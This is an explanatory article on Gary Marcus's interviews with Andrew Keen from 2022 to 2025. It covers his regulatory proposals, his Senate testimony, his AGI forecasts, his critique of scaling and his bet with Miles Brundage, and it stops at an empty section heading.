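# Gary Marcus on Andrew Keen's podcast Keen On, 2023–2025

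## What did Gary Marcus and Andrew Keen record together?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content from patterns learned from large amounts of data. From November 2022 to around the start of 2026, he gave the writer Andrew Keen at least six interviews for Keen's podcast, *Keen On*, now *Keen On America*. The first appeared nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the later ones, they discussed who should regulate the companies that make generative AI, when human-level AI will arrive, and whether OpenAI's business can cover its costs.

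### The guest and the host

Marcus came to AI from psychology. He researched how people acquire language, and Columbia Business School's *Citi Fellows Program* lists him as an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and then Robust.AI, a robotics company.

Marcus's long-standing complaint is narrower than hostility to AI. He thinks deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is useful but insufficient. In *The New Yorker* in 2012 he wrote that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", and he was still showing the line on his slides in May 2023. *Rebooting AI* (2019), which he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, makes the case at book length. Keen introduced him as its author in 2022. Marcus has kept writing since,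 and Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists articles by him on jobs and on AI legislation from April and May 2026.

Keen, a British-born writer who lives in San Francisco, attacked the internet industry while much of the press still admired it. In *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), he argued that free amateur content was wrecking professional journalism, music and publishing. In *Keen On America*, he describes his show as daily interviews and counts nearly 2,800 episodes since it launched on the technology news site TechCrunch in 2010.

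Keen criticizes Silicon Valley over culture and power, while Marcus began by questioning whether its products work. Their views overlap enough to make Keen a friendly host, so the interviews are not a hostile test of Marcus's views. In 2024 Keen On America introduced Marcus as one of the most "outspoken or prescient" experts in the field, and the later episode on 2026 called his warnings "eerily accurate". Keen discloses in his biography on the episode pages that his wife is Google's vice-president of litigation and discovery.

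### The recordings

| Date | Episode | Length | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2022 | *Why Smart Machines Will Probably Never Replicate the Human Act of Writing* | 37:32 | AI and the work of writers |
| 30 December 2022 | *Why We're Going to Need More Human Intelligence and More Liberal Arts Education* | 34 minutes | Education, a month after ChatGPT's release |
| Mid-September 2024 | Episode 2190 | 46:51 | Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley* |
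| Around the turn of 2025 | Episode 2289 | 41:43 | When human-level AI will arrive |
| August or September 2025 | GPT-5 episode | 35:20 | OpenAI's release of GPT-5 |
| Late 2025 or early January 2026 | Predictions for 2026 | Unknown | The new year |

Only the two dates in 2022 are exact. The date of episode 2190 is estimated from the book, which Keen calls new. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) gives the book's publication date as 17 September 2024.

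At exactly one episode a day, the show would have reached episode 2289 from there in late December. Keen On America's notes to that episode mention "his acclaimed 2024 book", which fits the very end of 2024 or the start of 2025. The predictions episode is part of a series of previews that Keen recorded around the new year. *What Disorder can we expect in 2026?* (Pack, 2025), dated 30 December 2025, is another, and Keen On America ended the series with a highlights show.

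There is no known recording from 2023. Literary Hub, a books website that carried the show at the time, did not date its page for the December 2022 conversation and may have posted it in the first days of January. That would explain a 2023 date for the conversation, which was their second of 2022.

### How far to trust the show notes

The episode pages have audio and a few paragraphs of notes, but no transcripts. Written evidence of what Marcus thought therefore comes from three sources that differ greatly in reliability: Keen's quotations from him, Keen's paraphrases, and the articles Marcus published in the same period.

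Keen's episode notes rarely quote Marcus directly. The notes to episode 2190 and the predictions episode quote no sentence of his, and those to episode 2289 quote one phrase. The page for the GPT-5 episode quotes him most, with a few remarks. Keen, who tends to dramatize, or his team wrote everything else on these pages.

Keen's notes for episode 2289 may overstate what Marcus said. Keen writes that Marcus "confidently predicts" artificial general intelligence by 2100, but the words he quotes, "of course we are getting to AGI eventually", contain no date. In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, an earlier exchange with the software engineer Grady Booch, Marcus had written that it would come "quite possibly before the end of this century". Marcus may have become more certain by the time he spoke to Keen, or Keen may have dropped the "quite possibly". The notes don't show which, and the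 difference matters to anyone who wants to hold Marcus to a forecast.

The figures in the episode notes need even more care. Keen On America's notes to the GPT-5 episode include five numbered points full of dollar amounts for OpenAI's revenue and losses, mostly without attribution, so a reader cannot tell whether a number came from Marcus, Keen or whoever drafted the summary. The notes also contain small errors. Those to episodes 2190 and 2289 call Geometric Intelligence "Geometric.AI", though it was named correctly in 2022. The notes are decent evidence of what the two men discussed but weak evidence of how strongly Marcus put it. Where he wrote on the same subject, his own text should take precedence.

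### Four terms behind the argument

A large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict text. In training, the network receives some text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log *p*(next fragment | text so far), which is zero only if the model gives every correct fragment a probability of one. To write, the trained model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

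In GZERO Media's *Is ChatGPT all it's cracked up to be?*, Marcus calls this "autocomplete on steroids". The phrase describes the bare model better than the finished product, to which developers add further training and tools such as web search.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations occur in good part because models are trained to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one, particularly on a subject the training text barely covers. An invented book title, for example, looks just like a real one. Marcus therefore treats hallucination as a consequence of the design, while many of his opponents saw it as a defect that better versions would fix.

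Scaling means improving models mainly by adding data, computing power and size. Larger models do predict text better, but Marcus disputes that better prediction leads to general intelligence. In February 2025, close to the date of episode 2289, Fortune ran an article by him under a headline stating that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". The claim covers only "pure" scaling, so the success of a system that combines a large model with another technique would not straightforwardly refute him. More recently, the organisers of World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a conversation between Marcus and the physicist Brian Greene, described the field as quietly giving up on "just scale it".

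Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the hardest of the four to define. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, describe it as a hypothetical stage at which an AI system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. They add that researchers do not agree on what exactly would qualify. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI, which makes it hard to score forecasts that do not define the term.

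### The two conversations of 2022

Marcus appeared on Keen's show near the end of a contentious year. In March 2022 he had published an essay in the science magazine *Nautilus* suggesting that deep learning might be approaching a wall. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* he later recalled arguing that scale was not everything and that the field had no serious solution to compositionality, the understanding of a whole in terms of its parts, which lets a reader tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog." He had also argued that hallucinations and unreliability would persist, and he expected no early answer to misinformation and factual error. LLMs, he said, would not lead to AGI, for which the field needed a new paradigm.

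Some of these claims could be wrong while others are right. Models could become far more reliable, which would weaken the claims in the middle of the list but leave open whether LLMs alone can reach AGI. LLMs could also reach AGI and still occasionally make things up, if "general" means as good as people, who also make things up.

The essay angered many researchers. In the slides for his May 2023 talk, Marcus described how opinion shifted over the rest of 2022. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 appeared in the spring, "Scale is all you need" became a slogan, and by May people were sharing memes that mocked the sceptics. The mood then changed as the driverless-car company Argo closed and people began to worry publicly about language models. This is Marcus's own account, and it favours him. By this account, his first interview with Keen came after sceptics had begun to get a hearing again but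 before the general public had tried ChatGPT.

The only written record of Marcus's argument in that interview is its title. Literary Hub uses the short form, *Why Smart Machines Will Probably Never Replicate the Human Act of Writing* (2022). Keen On's longer version adds that writers should view AI suspiciously, "Like a Hawk". Those three words are in quotation marks and are probably Marcus's. The advice follows from the *Nautilus* essay, because a language model writes true and false sentences in the same confident style, so a writer who uses its draft has to check all of them.

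The rest of the title is harder to reconcile with Marcus's views. He believes that AGI will come eventually, and AGI is usually defined as being able to do any cognitive task that a person can, including writing. "Probably never" would therefore contradict his own view if it applied to all future machines and to the text they produce. He may have meant only machines of the present kind, or he may have meant that "the human act of writing" includes more than the text, such as having something to say and wanting to say it. A headline from a host or a web editor is not enough to conclude that Marcus predicted machines will never write as well as people.

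The second conversation followed on 30 December, a month after ChatGPT's release. Its argument, too, has to be inferred from the title. Literary Hub's title begins *Why We're Going to Need More Human Intelligence and More Liberal Arts* and goes on to mention "Our Imminent Age of AI". Based on what Marcus was writing that year, he probably argued that if software can produce fluent paragraphs on any subject but can't be relied on to get them right, the scarce skill is knowing enough history, science or literature to notice mistakes, and that a liberal arts education is one way to gain that knowledge. "Imminent" sounds more like Keen's word than Marcus's, since Marcus had spent the year telling people to calm down about AGI.

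The show used the same notes for both conversations, a one-paragraph biography of Marcus as the author of *Rebooting AI*, so they don't describe what he and Keen discussed in either one. An undated page on the Keen On America site has the same text and could belong to either conversation.

The next known recording came more than twenty months later, and Marcus's public role had changed in the meantime. On 16 May 2023 he testified before the United States Senate. A week later, his slides covered the dangers of language models under the heading "Risks, plural". When he returned to Keen's show in September 2024, he had a book to promote about what governments and citizens should do about the companies that build language models.

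## What did Marcus want done about Silicon Valley's power over AI?

Marcus wanted governments to treat widely used AI systems much as they treat new medicines. Outside experts would review a system before its release, auditors would keep checking it afterwards, and its maker would pay for the harm it did. He set out these proposals in *Taming Silicon Valley* and returned to Keen's show to discuss the book in episode 2190.

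Keen's notes to the episode include the accusation but almost nothing about what Marcus wanted done. Keen On America describes "AI barons", billionaires such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose plans for AI serve themselves and leave out everyone else. Keen adds that Marcus thinks human agency matters most in technology.

In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus explains what he meant by agency. "We aren't passive passengers on this journey," he writes. One of his examples is Meta's decision, after an internal discussion, to release Llama 2, a language model that anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copies, so the public would share the consequences if Meta had misjudged the danger. Marcus calls the decision tricky, and he objects that a single company made it for everybody.

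### Why he would not leave it to the companies

Marcus's argument starts with who pays for the harm AI does. In his interview with Hendrix that month, he compared AI companies to factories that dumped chemicals in the water and left society to deal with them. Economists call such costs negative externalities. A company that doesn't pay for the damage it does to outsiders will release products it would otherwise hold back. Marcus's examples include fake nude pictures of teenage girls, cloned voices used in sham kidnappings, and biased software that turns down job applicants.

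Marcus's case for regulation does not depend on AI becoming much more capable. On the podcast page for Center for Humane Technology's *We Have to Get It Right* (2024), the hosts say he believes society is unprepared even for the AI it already has. Keen's notes to episode 2289 give the eventual arrival of AGI as another reason to regulate.

Marcus's best evidence that money changed the companies' behaviour is how Microsoft handled two chatbots. In 2016 it withdrew Tay less than a day after release because the chatbot was repeating Nazi slogans. In February 2023 its chatbot Sydney urged the *New York Times* writer Kevin Roose to leave his wife, and Microsoft made small changes and kept it running. Between the two incidents, ChatGPT had come out and chatbots had gone from research projects to a possible source of enormous income. The comparison is a good one because both chatbots came from the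 same company, though Microsoft may also have thought Sydney was easier to fix.

Marcus also criticizes Silicon Valley's influence over opinion and policy. In *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, a chapter excerpted in Fortune, Marcus (2024) argues that executives promise huge profits and breakthroughs, which makes politicians afraid to interfere, and then play down the harm. Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, said in May 2023 that governments should wait for real damage before regulating, and doubted that anyone had yet suffered a thousand dollars' worth. Marcus likens this to the cigarette makers' demands for more proof. He also accuses Altman of misleading the Senate by omission. Altman testified that he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention his stock in the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had some.

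The chapter is less convincing about executives' motives. Marcus suggests that they talk about human extinction partly to make their products sound powerful and to distract from present harms. He offers no direct evidence of this, and he conceded to Hendrix that he didn't know what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, really believes.

Marcus's conclusion that voluntary promises fail does not depend on the speculation about motives. Dozens of technology leaders signed a statement in May 2023 warning that AI might cause human extinction, and Marcus could find none who had slowed down afterwards. A company that holds back alone risks losing customers to its rivals, so even a sincere promise is hard to keep. A law that binds all of them reduces that risk.

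### From the pause letter to the Senate

Marcus made most of his proposals in the spring of 2023. In March he joined a call for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, by signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. On 18 April he and Reuel proposed a more permanent measure, an international agency, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, an article for *The Economist*. They cited warnings about cybercrime, the design of toxins, and misinformation before the 2024 American election.

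Four weeks later he testified beside Altman at a Senate hearing, whose transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules. Marcus proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, an agency that could monitor products and recall them, and public money for research into more trustworthy AI. Altman asked for a licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits.

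When Marcus raised the idea of an international agency, Altman broke in to "echo support". He thought the United States could get other countries to accept common standards because of its power over the companies and the supply of advanced chips. Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that Altman had already told him of his support before the hearing began, and that he had answered, "Terrific, you should tell the Senate."

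Marcus and Altman disagreed about which AI systems should need oversight. Altman wanted licences for models above a threshold of capability, and he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was not meant for what existing models could do, so it would not have covered ChatGPT. Marcus wanted a review whenever a company planned to release a product to roughly 100 million people, which would have included ChatGPT.

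### How the remedies would work

*Taming Silicon Valley* contains eleven demands, although the publisher's blurb on Skeptic's page for the book puts the number at eight. Marcus's written answers to senators, sent on 13 June 2023 after the hearing, explain how several of the demands would work.

In *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), Marcus proposed that companies be allowed to use copyrighted work only if its owner opts in: "If you train on it, you buy a license to it." After a transition of perhaps three years, any system that couldn't identify the sources of its output and compensate their creators would lose legal access to copyrighted material.

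Unless someone invented a way to trace sources, that deadline would bar today's kind of model from using copyrighted work, even where the company had bought a licence. Marcus told Hendrix that generative AI cannot trace its output to its sources, because training breaks them into small pieces and the model reassembles likely combinations. An image generator asked for an Italian plumber may produce Nintendo's Mario without any indication that it has copied him. Marcus meant the deadline to push companies towards a different technology. When OpenAI told Britain's House of Lords that it could not train leading models without copyrighted material, Marcus replied that the company could pay for the material.

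Transparency would require companies to disclose what they trained on. Artists could then ask for payment, and researchers could look for political or other bias. Marcus told the senators that disclosure also matters for testing. If a test's questions were already in the training data, a model may reproduce the answers, and its score then doesn't show how well it will handle something new.

His liability proposal had to deal with harms that are hard to trace. The less likely victims are to identify the company responsible and win in court, the less that company can expect to pay for the damage. Marcus wanted to improve victims' chances by licensing systems and requiring watermarks, signals in the output that identify the system behind it. He also wanted companies to answer for some indirect harm, such as the mass production of misinformation with their tools. He thought existing law was a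 poor fit. Defamation cases usually depend on intent, which software lacks, and Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, was written for companies that reproduce content rather than generate it.

Marcus's proposal for approval before release was modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine's benefits justify its risks. A small research deployment would need little more than registration. For a large deployment, the company would have to submit a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or further safeguards. After release, independent auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the company would have to cooperate.

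Marcus's own example at the hearing shows a problem with comparing AI models to drugs. He was frightened by Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model use the internet and work with source code with little supervision. Someone outside OpenAI had built it within weeks of the company releasing plugins for ChatGPT. A pill stays the same after approval, but other people can build new products on an AI model, so reviewers would have to anticipate what those people might do. Regulation would therefore have to rely more on checks after release than it does for drugs.

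Marcus wanted a national agency, perhaps at Cabinet level, to run all this. He told Hendrix that senators can't write a new law for each version of GPT, just as they don't review trial data for the weight-loss drug Wegovy. He praised the Federal Trade Commission's work against fraud but doubted that a few people in each of ten agencies could keep up with AI by working on it part-time. He did not expect Congress to create the agency soon.

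Marcus's proposal for an international agency was vaguer. He argued that companies would welcome one because nobody wants to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. At various times he cited CERN, the European physics laboratory, and welcomed proposals modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These institutions are very different, since CERN does research and the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. When asked how a world body would get its authority, he told the senators that the question was probably "over my pay grade".

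In the book, Marcus also calls for government research funding and tax incentives for socially useful AI, and he invites readers to boycott companies that don't pay artists and writers. He told Hendrix that six months without generative AI would have an amazing effect on the industry. He also told him that he was "not super optimistic" and had not written the book assuming he would win.

### The danger of the wrong rules

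Marcus had worried from the start about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. In *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, in the slides for his talk at the International Monetary Fund a week after the hearing, he called it "the nightmare" and described a future in which a few companies, more powerful than states, write rules that shut out competition.

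Altman's enthusiasm for licences was a concrete example of the worry, because a licence that costs millions protects companies that can already afford one. Marcus, who had sat three feet from Altman, judged him at least partly sincere. He thought Altman's sincerity made little difference, since Microsoft, which was rumoured to have access to all of OpenAI's models, could race ahead whatever Altman felt. As a safeguard, Marcus wanted independent scientists, ethicists and civil society to help draft the rules.

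Giving outsiders a say in regulation might stop companies from writing the rules, but it would not make compliance cheaper. The lighter treatment of small deployments would help new competitors more, but a start-up whose product suddenly became popular would need approval just as it was trying to grow.

### Objections

Keith Teare, a technology entrepreneur and regular guest of Keen's, had already argued the opposing case on the show in April and May 2023, saying that pausing or regulating AI was impractical. He was right about the pause, which the leading laboratories did not adopt. His view of regulation has proved less accurate, since several American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models.

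At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, objected in more detail to a new agency, arguing that existing regulators already knew their fields and could act at once. She wanted "precision regulation", with strict rules for risky uses of AI and few for harmless ones. This is a serious alternative, since a model's danger depends heavily on how people use it. Hirono answered that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to regulate by use alone. Senator Chris Coons added that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed.

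Others object that compliance would crush small firms. In the book, Marcus replies by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that sandwich shops and hairdressers face far more regulation than AI companies and still open in the tens of thousands. This shows that small businesses can survive some regulation. It doesn't show what a safety case would cost, and hairdressers don't have to run the equivalent of a clinical trial.

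A newer complaint is that state laws would create too many different sets of rules. A writer for Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, warned that if several states copied an early version of New York's RAISE bill, AI laboratories would need different auditors in different states, each using different measures. The article *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, from an advocacy group, makes the same case against Illinois's SB 315. It quotes the bill's own lead sponsor in the state House, Daniel Didech, who said that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and preferred a federal approach. Marcus would probably agree, since he told the Senate in 2023 that separate rules for Missouri and California would be wasteful. The complaint doesn't apply to his own plan, which was for a national agency.

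### What the law required by December 2026

The states still acted first. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It also creates an oversight office that can make rules, which is the closest either law comes to the agency Marcus wanted.

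Illinois comes closest to meeting Marcus's demand for outside checks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement begins in 2028. New York's early bill included a yearly third-party inspection, but the final act does not.

None of the three laws meets Marcus's larger demands by requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model or authors' permission before training on their work. The state laws deal mainly with catastrophes, while Marcus wanted auditors to look for bias and misinformation. They also apply to big developers, which California identifies by $500 million in revenue and 10²⁶ computing operations in training, whereas Marcus would have based coverage on how many people a product reaches.

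By then Marcus had endorsed a more cautious position. *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* (Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques, 2026), a Fortune essay from May, proposes a three-stage test. Legislators should first replace "AI" with "software" in a bill and ask whether existing law already covers the harm. If it does, official guidance is enough. If not, they should weigh the bill's effects on harm, national security, innovation and competition. A bill that passes the first two stages must then put the duty on whoever can prevent the harm, still work if people switch to unregulated substitutes, allow for revision, and be enforceable.

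Sonnenfeld and his co-authors have mixed views of California's and New York's laws, which they think put too much of the burden on developers when the harm mostly arises in deployment. They are more critical of mandatory approval of frontier models, which they say would protect the largest companies, miss open-source alternatives and require expertise that no federal agency yet has. In the same essay, they credit Marcus with proposing FDA-style vetting to the Senate in 2023.

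The essay only partly reverses Marcus's earlier position. In 2023 he proposed reviewing large deployments, which partly answers the point about where harm arises, and he wanted a new agency because the existing ones lacked expertise. The essay leaves room for "a better version" of approval and supports one limited to offensive hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *US AI policy is a clumsy mess*, his own note on the essay, Marcus says the aim was to supply a framework, not to favour particular bills. He also had two co-authors, so it is hard to know who insisted on which points.

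Marcus's position changed more clearly on voluntary action by companies. Anthropic had withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public because it could carry out cyberattacks on its own, and had shared what it knew with the government and other companies so that they could prepare. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors present this as an example to follow that needed no new legal powers. In 2024 Marcus had dismissed the companies' safety talk as a way of distracting the public, but he was now recommending Anthropic's conduct to others.

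## Why did Marcus call human-level AI inevitable but distant?

Marcus thinks machines will eventually match human intelligence, but he also thinks today's language models lack abilities that nobody yet knows how to give them. Keen opened his notes to episode 2289 with the optimistic part of this view because he thought it notable that a leading sceptic "admits" AGI is coming.

### The forecast and its dates

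Marcus's forecast in the notes from Keen On America is Keen's paraphrase, except for the undated remark that "of course we are getting to AGI eventually". According to Keen, Marcus thinks AGI won't arrive in 2027 or perhaps even 2050, but will arrive by 2100, and that probably nobody has yet invented the technology needed to achieve it.

Marcus's other statements fit this outline but give different dates. In June 2024 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote to him to confirm that he still expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus (2024) stood by his own prediction that it would not come by then. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a software company's summary of an interview from 2026, reports his view that the remaining problems will take at least a decade to solve. These statements give earliest dates rather than best guesses, since "at least a decade" in 2026 is consistent with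 expecting AGI in 2037 or in 2090. The only sign that Marcus leans towards the second half of the century is in Keen's notes.

Keen concludes from the forecast that there is a "desperate need to regulate AI before it regulates us". This doesn't follow from the dates alone, because if AGI is many decades away and will use a technology that doesn't exist yet, legislators have time to wait and can't know what they would be regulating. The argument needs another premise, such as the harm AI already does, which was Marcus's main reason for wanting regulation.

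Marcus suggested another link at a conference in December 2025, when he said that LLMs give people a chance to think about what a world with AGI would be like, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. He also said that nobody can really align LLMs, or make them reliably behave as people intend, because a model told not to hallucinate still does. If developers can't yet make a chatbot follow that instruction, they have a reason to work on alignment before the systems become more powerful.

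### Why he thinks text prediction falls short

Marcus's objection is older than LLMs. As a doctoral student, he worked with the psychologist Steven Pinker on how children learn the English past tense, and compared the children with neural networks. The networks depended heavily on similarity to verbs they had been trained on, but people can add "-ed" to almost anything, as when Pinker wrote that Boris Yeltsin had out-Gorbacheved Gorbachev.

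In 1998 he reported experiments with a much simpler rule, f(x) = x, which copies the input. He explained to Brian Greene in the World Science Festival conversation that he wrote the numbers in binary and trained a network only on numbers with the same last digit. The network learned those examples and correctly copied most new numbers with that ending, but it failed on numbers with the other ending.

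The way such networks learn explains the failure. Suppose every number in training ends in 0. The output unit for the last digit can then get every example right by always producing 0. The usual training algorithm changes a connection's weight in proportion to *δx*, where *x* is the incoming signal and *δ* measures the error. If *x* is 0 in every example, the weight never changes, so the network learns nothing about what to do with a 1. A person shown the same examples would probably guess that the rule was "copy the number".

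Marcus describes the training data as a cloud of points. Networks do reasonably well inside the cloud but begin to break down outside it. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that people avoid this problem by using a kind of mental algebra, with rules that apply to any value of a variable, and that neural networks would need symbols to do the same.

Marcus applies the same diagnosis to LLMs, which he says build "an approximation of how people use words". Such a system hallucinates, and it may not apply a rule correctly in an unfamiliar case. He says LLMs lack world models, which are internal representations of things and how they relate. A system with a world model could check its sentences against it.

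On this account, scaling helps but doesn't solve the problem. More data makes the cloud bigger, so more questions fall inside it and test scores rise, but some questions still fall outside it. Marcus (2025) estimated in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that scaling would be enough for AGI. He thinks many of them were extrapolating naively. His favourite illustration is a joke about a father whose baby doubled its weight in a month, so he expected it to weigh a trillion pounds by college.

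The weak point in Marcus's argument is the step from small networks in 1998 to LLMs. A current model can easily copy a binary number, whatever its last digit. Marcus says the general pattern has held for nearly thirty years, but the range of what networks can handle has grown enormously. If it grows to include nearly everything people want done, the remaining limit will matter much less.

### Multiplication with and without a calculator

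Suppose a factory orders 4,738 machines at $6,291 each and someone asks an LLM for the total. The answer is $29,806,758. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so this one may never have appeared in the model's training data.

An LLM that answers at once, without tools, has to write the number from left to right. Rough estimation gives the first digits, and the last digit is easy because 8 × 1 = 8. The middle digits are harder because they depend on most of the digits in both numbers and on the carries between columns. The model might write a wrong answer such as $29,814,358, which has the right length, first digits and last digit.

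The schoolbook method multiplies every digit *aᵢ* of one number by every digit *bⱼ* of the other, shifts each result to the correct column and adds the results: Σ *aᵢbⱼ*10ⁱ⁺ʲ. It works for numbers of any length, including ones nobody has ever multiplied. A calculator carries out an equivalent rule exactly.

An LLM can pass arithmetic to a calculator. When a question calls for multiplication, the LLM writes "4738 * 6291" in a form that ordinary software can run, then puts the result in a sentence. This is a small neurosymbolic system, one that combines a neural network with explicit rules, logic or structured knowledge. The network handles varied human language, while the symbolic part does the steps that must be exact. The answer can still be wrong if the LLM misses a discount mentioned in the order, because the calculator only does the arithmetic.

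Even without a calculator, an LLM makes far fewer multiplication mistakes if it writes out the steps of long multiplication before it answers. It is still less dependable than a calculator, but it is a neural network following a rule, which fits Marcus's argument less well.

### Do AI agents prove him right?

Marcus thinks the companies have quietly accepted his argument. He told Greene that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from the "harness", the software around a model that lets it run programs, use tools and repeat a task until it succeeds. He calls the harness symbolic AI because it consists of loops, conditional statements and Python interpreters. According to Antithesis, he gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as an example.

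Marcus has a good case against anyone who said that a bigger network alone would be enough. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets exact information from outside the network, much as an LLM does when it uses a calculator. But nearly all software contains loops and conditionals. If those are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, any useful product built on an LLM will qualify, and no such product's success could be evidence against his view.

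A test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to assign the credit. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports its results on ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI agent has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The harness made a large difference, as Marcus would expect, but it did so by giving the model access to its own earlier reasoning, which is closer to memory than to logic. The high score is also awkward for him because the test was designed to be unfamiliar.

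### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024, at about the time of episode 2289, Marcus put his forecast to a public test by making a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks and agree that doing eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
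| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

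If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. Both have promised to donate the money either way, so the result only decides who picks the charities. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident (10/11) for the bet to be fair to him. Marcus could accept it even if he thought he would probably lose, and he and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

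A panel of judges will decide the bet, which may take months. One system need not do all the tasks, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count. The judges can also accept a task that nobody has attempted if it is feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The bet leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so AI could meet its terms and still fall short of a definition of AGI that includes robotics.

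The bet is not due to be settled before the end of 2027. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*), but that was before nearly all the progress described below. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) expected that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. He was still citing the list in September 2026. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) doubted Musk's claim that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He said that people could still write prize-worthy novels and avoid making things up, while machines struggled with both.

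AI could win the bet without writing a great book or film, but it would then have to do all six of the easier tasks, translate proofs and make a major discovery. Proof translation has advanced quickly. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete computer-checkable version of the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The clarified terms of the bet are stricter, suggesting success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The remaining obstacle may be one of the more routine tasks, such as writing 10,000 lines of code, where a single bug counts as failure.

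### Could the missing method arrive soon?

Even if Marcus is right that LLMs can't become AGI by themselves, AGI might still be close. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), where he names Marcus as one of the sceptics he has in mind. Alexander asks how big the missing idea has to be. For comparison, the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was nine years old when he wrote, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010.

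He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. His figures fit a formula in which the chance of the next breakthrough within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*), where *a* is the number of years since the last one. This gives an even chance of an advance as big as the transformer within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, the chance is even within 16 years and 25% within about five.

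The same formula leaves a 25% chance that an advance like the transformer takes more than 27 years, and one like deep learning more than 48. Lindy's Law is also crude, since it uses only the age of the last breakthrough and doesn't account for the difficulty of the next. Alexander's calculation still shows that "we need a new idea" is a poor reason to rule out AGI in the early 2030s.

Marcus expects a new idea to spread fast. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. There are also many more researchers than before, and AI can increasingly help them.

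Marcus expects a longer wait because several things are missing. Antithesis lists better world models, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to derive structured representations from raw data. If these were three independent problems, each with an even chance of being solved within nine years, the chance of solving all three by then would be one in eight. But they may not be independent, because a system that learned good world models would probably get better at reasoning about space as well.

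Marcus's praise for hybrid agents makes his forecast of a long wait harder to defend. If the laboratories have already begun to combine neural networks with symbols, they have started making the change he said they needed. He can reply, without contradicting himself, that hybrids are necessary but not sufficient. His forecast then depends on how hard the remaining problems are, which the old experiments with neural networks can't establish.

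### The evidence of 2026

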